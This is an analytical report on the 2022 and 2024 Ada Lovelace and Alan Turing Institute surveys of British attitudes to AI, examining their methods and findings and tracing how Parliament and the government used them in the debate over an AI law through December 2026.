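The Ada Lovelace Institute's other work is easier to find in parliamentary publications than the survey is. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023, almost three months after the survey results came out. The report's passages on access to data and legal liability draw on written evidence from the Institute, and those on privacy and facial recognition quote Michael Birtwistle, who worked on AI law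 and policy there, but none of these passages cites the survey.

The omission is most noticeable in the section on privacy. The committee warned that organisations could use personal information "in ways beyond what the public wants", but cited no polling on what that was. The survey had relevant figures, such as the 57% of respondents who were concerned that smart speakers would gather personal information that could end up with third parties.

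The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for an AI bill in the next King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws. It was concerned about Britain's position in the world and argued that, without a serious effort, the rules of other jurisdictions might become the default. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute also wanted the government to do more, but this agreement is not evidence that the institutes influenced the committee or the reverse.

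Public opinion also came up in the House of Lords on 24 July 2023, seven weeks after the survey was published. Lord Ravensdale opened a debate on advanced AI by suggesting, among other things, that the government give its five principles a statutory basis, but he cited no polling. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, then asked how ministers would determine what the public would tolerate, particularly in defence. According to Hansard (2023), the official record, he said this was very difficult to measure if people were not well informed, and referred to polling by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. He did not mention the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, which had included questions about autonomous weapons.

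Written citations don't capture all of a survey's influence, since politicians also learn about research from briefings and the news. The peers in the July debate had received briefings beforehand, and some of those could have included the survey. The Commons inquiry continued for almost a year after the results came out. It ended on 28 May, five weeks before the general election, with the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). It is unclear whether the survey played any part in that final report.

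## The second survey and the debate over an AI law, 2024 to 2026

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute repeated the survey in late 2024 and found more concern about AI than two years earlier. Concern about using it to assess eligibility for welfare benefits rose the most, from 44% to 59%. The share of people who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. The two surveys differ in several ways, so not all of these increases are good evidence that opinion changed. Peers have quoted the results in Parliament, but in December 2026 the government still had no timetable for an AI bill.

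### Who took part and what they rated

NatCen collected the answers between 25 October and 24 November 2024. It invited 5,650 members of its random probability panel, and 3,513 of them (62%) took part, including 222 by telephone. The sample covered Northern Ireland as well as Great Britain.

Everyone answered questions about the same eight uses of AI. Six came from the first survey: police facial recognition, welfare eligibility, cancer risk, loan repayment, robotic care assistants and driverless cars. The institutes added large language models and mental health chatbots. Each rating now came from the whole sample instead of half of it, but the list was much shorter and no longer included job screening, targeted advertising or autonomous weapons, which had all worried most respondents in 2022.

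The institutes also wanted enough answers from groups that national surveys tend to miss. The final sample included 433 Asian and 198 Black respondents, 1,319 people on low incomes and 962 with low digital skills. The institutes had hoped for at least 380 Black respondents, but NatCen's panel had only 353 Black members, and NatCen invited all of them. The national figures are weighted so that each of these groups counts in proportion to its share of the population.

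Large language models had quickly become familiar. By late 2024, 61% of people had heard of them and 40% had used one for at least one of the tasks in the questionnaire. Most people (63%) saw them as beneficial and 47% were concerned, for a net benefit score of 0.38. Mental health chatbots scored much lower, at −0.56, with 36% seeing them as beneficial and 63% concerned. Only 7% had used one. The Ada Lovelace Institute equates that 7% with about two million people, which is too low, because 7% of the 68.3 million people cited in its footnote is 4.8 million, although that includes children.

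### Police facial recognition and ethnicity

The larger samples allowed a comparison that was not possible with the first survey. Police facial recognition concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public. Before weighting, the margins of error are about 7 points for the Black sample and 5 for the Asian sample. Weighting widens them, but chance is still unlikely to explain gaps of 18 and 13 points.

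These respondents were not more negative about AI in general. In both groups, 80% saw large language models as beneficial, well above the national figure. But more than 60% of each group feared that facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 54% of the public.

It is less clear how much of the gap remains between otherwise similar people. In the institutes' regression, Black respondents' lower net scores were not statistically significant after controlling for characteristics such as income and education. *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), analysed the same survey with different controls, including political views, and found significantly lower scores for police facial recognition among Black (by 0.36) and Asian (by 0.39) respondents. The result for Black respondents therefore depends on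 the statistical model, which is not surprising with fewer than 200 people in that group.

### Which changes are convincing

Benefit ratings changed little between the surveys, while concern grew.

| Use of AI | Saw benefit, 2022 | Saw benefit, 2024 | Were concerned, 2022 | Were concerned, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 86% | 91% | 34% | 39% |
| Welfare eligibility | 46% | 47% | 44% | 59% |
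| Driverless cars | 47% | 45% | 72% | 75% |

Cancer prediction remained popular, but its net benefit score fell from 1.58 to 1.34. The share who saw a benefit barely moved (88% to 86%), so greater concern is probably the main reason for the drop.

The institutes write that concern rose significantly for all six repeated uses. However, NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary of the same survey, makes an exception for driverless cars. NatCen's version is safer. The simple formula for the margin of error gives about 2.5 points for the difference between the two surveys, so a 3-point rise would just be significant. With a realistic allowance for weighting, the margin is around 3.5 points and the rise could be due to chance.

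The institutes also contradict themselves about public opinion on the use of AI in welfare in 2022. Their summary counts it among the five uses for which benefit outweighed concern, but a later passage gives it a negative score "as in the previous survey wave". The published score for 2022 was 0.04, so opinion was almost balanced. By 2024, concern clearly outweighed benefit.

The 15-point rise for welfare is much too large to be due to chance, but changes in method could have contributed to it. The institutes warn that comparisons between the surveys are "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time", noting that each survey interviewed different people and that the second deliberately over-sampled some groups.

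Adding Northern Ireland to the survey made almost no difference to the result. Its residents were about 4% of the sample, so even if all of them had ticked "laws and regulations", the figure for Great Britain alone would still have been about 71%.

Moving from Kantar's panel to NatCen's could matter more, because the two companies recruit differently and their panel members may have different attitudes. For example, NatCen's panel may lean further to the left. Sippy and colleagues found that left-wing respondents gave welfare assessment a lower net score than right-wing respondents did (−0.6 against 0.2), and the gap was nearly as wide for police facial recognition (0.8 against 1.5). A more left-wing panel would therefore probably have lowered both overall scores, but the score for facial recognition hardly fell, from 1.23 to 1.17.

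The second survey's new definition of AI mentioned systems that generate text, images, music or videos. Respondents also rated welfare assessment alongside a different set of technologies, which could have affected how worrying it seemed. Without an experiment that varies the questionnaire, we can't tell how much these changes affected the answers.

Concern probably rose, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Publicity about AI in the welfare system is unlikely to explain the increase, because about as many people had heard of this use in 2024 (18%) as in 2022 (19%). People may have become more wary of AI in general, or of automated decisions about people in need.

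### Why 72% may overstate the change

The rise from 62% to 72% comes from a tick-list question, and people in the second survey ticked many items on such lists more often. For police facial recognition, the share expecting faster identification of criminals and missing persons rose from 77% to 89%, and the share worried that the police would rely on it too much rose from 46% to 57%. For cancer prediction, the share expecting less human error rose from 53% to 64%, and the share worried about overreliance rose from 56% to 64%.

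People also ticked more benefits, which we would not expect if they had only become more worried about AI. Some of them may have read the lists more carefully or been readier to tick whatever seemed reasonable, and survey panels could differ in this way. On the question about comfort, the share who ticked a way to appeal to a human also rose, from 59% to 65%.

Ticking more items can't fully explain the increase, because some answers didn't rise. The share who feared false accusations from facial recognition stayed at 54%, and the share who thought it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake fell from 48% to 45%. Respondents also gave each use a single, separate concern rating, and those ratings rose too. Both datasets are public, so researchers could check whether people ticked more items on average in 2024 and how much of the 10-point rise remains after adjusting for that.

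The question on explanations and accuracy would be a useful check, since people could choose only one statement. The institutes report that 37% thought humans should always make the decisions, up from 31% in 2022. They describe this as little change, although 6 points is more than chance would normally produce. But NatCen also gives 31% for 2024, which may be the 2022 figure carried over by mistake.

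### Who should keep AI safe

In 2022, 41% of people said that an independent regulator should be most responsible for the safe use of AI. In 2024 the figure was 58%, and the same share chose the companies developing AI. The increase may not reflect greater support for a regulator, because people could choose no more than two options in the first survey, and the second survey's report doesn't give a limit.

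The published percentages suggest that people could choose more than two options. In England, which supplied 84% of the sample, 30% chose a committee with citizen involvement and 35% chose international standards bodies. Adding these to the two national figures of 58% gives 181%. If people could choose only two options, the total could not exceed 200%, leaving less than 20 points for the government, independent scientists and anyone else. But in Wales, 37% chose independent scientists. The 41% and the 58% are therefore probably answers to different questions.

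The institutes also asked how important it was for the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, to have certain powers over AI. The power to stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm was important to 88% of respondents. This is more direct evidence of support for regulation than the question about comfort. But the question doesn't mention drawbacks, and few people would object to stopping something described as seriously harmful.

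### Political views and regulation

Sippy and colleagues expected left-wing people to be keener on regulation, and they were, slightly. Among the most left-wing third of respondents, 76% ticked laws and regulations, compared with 70% of the most right-wing third. The gap was wider between libertarians (77%) and authoritarians (67%). The chapter calls such differences marginal, although the 10-point gap is as large as the rise between the two surveys. More clearly, large majorities in all four groups ticked this option.

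Holding other characteristics constant, people with basic digital skills also had about 1.7 times the odds of ticking laws and regulations, as did people on higher incomes. This is surprising if the question measures a desire for protection, because people on low incomes were more concerned about AI. They may have doubted that laws would help them. Or people with more education, money and digital confidence may just tick more boxes, which would explain why all three were also associated with ticking approval by a government regulator.

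### The December 2025 poll

In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a poll of 1,928 adults that covered only regulation. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Parker (2025), a member of the Institute's staff, used the poll in the opinion piece *Great (public) expectations* to argue that the government was moving away from what the public wanted.

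The 41% and 58% are the shares of people who picked a regulator from a list of possible bodies, whereas the 89% is the share who supported having one when the poll asked. The 89% therefore doesn't show a further rise from 41% and 58%, since someone who would put companies first could still support a regulator.

Support for strict rules was weaker when the poll mentioned a competing aim. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later told the House of Lords that 48% rejected the idea of lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries. By his figures, at least four in ten people supported the regulator but did not reject lighter rules.

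### The surveys in Parliament

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July was more tentative. UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government's hands-off approach, survey finds* (2025) quotes the speech's promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

No bill had appeared by 25 March 2025, when the institutes published the second survey. This time the headline of the press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI* (2025), stayed close to the survey question. UKTN, however, reported the finding as a demand for regulation, and NatCen reported it as support for regulation.

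Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for an AI bill, cited the survey in the House of Lords on 17 November 2025. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), he said that 72% of those surveyed would feel more comfortable with AI if it were "specifically regulated". That is a fair paraphrase, but he then argued for a single bill covering the whole economy, which the survey question had not asked about. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, had already said that she could not confirm the timing of any bill.

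Within three weeks an AI law looked even less likely. Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, noted that the Institute's December poll came out a day after the technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future. The King's Speech of May 2026 included a bill to let companies test new products under relaxed rules, but no AI bill.

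Lord Holmes secured a debate on the subject on 4 June 2026. As Hansard (2026) records, he quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Lord Clement-Jones cited the 89%. Opponents of a new regulator did not dispute the polling. Lord Young of Acton argued that red tape would favour large companies over new ones, and Lord Markham argued that no single regulator could cover every field in which people use AI.

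Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposed a single regulator, asked why the government had dropped its commitment. Baroness Lloyd replied, without mentioning public opinion, that AI has many applications and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors.

Peers described the polling less exactly as they repeated it. On 16 July 2026, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer asked whether Britain would copy Australia's plan for compulsory AI standards, and said that nine in ten people clearly wanted this. If the peer meant the 89% figure, it came from a question about a regulator with enforcement powers, not Australian-style standards. The minister again defended rules specific to each context.

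### Where the law stood in December 2026

In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would be a substantial power, but not the general AI law that Lord Holmes wanted.

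Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for such a law in September. The government responded on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee of senior MPs that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed further laws. He wants the G20 to reach an agreement at its summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the government had set no timetable for an AI bill.

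In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, warning that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Neither survey had asked people whether they would accept that risk.

No government decision in this period can be traced to the surveys. Ministers did not cite them in the Lords exchanges, and policy moved away from a general AI law after both the 72% and the 89% figures appeared. The renewed interest in safeguards in late 2026 had another source. In the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, about companies using AI to build their next models. The surveys covered matters such as welfare, policing and chatbots,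 but not that risk.

The October clause resembles two of the powers that the second survey asked about: monitoring the risks of AI systems and getting safety information from developers. The resemblance is not evidence that the survey influenced the clause, because governments have their own reasons to want such powers.
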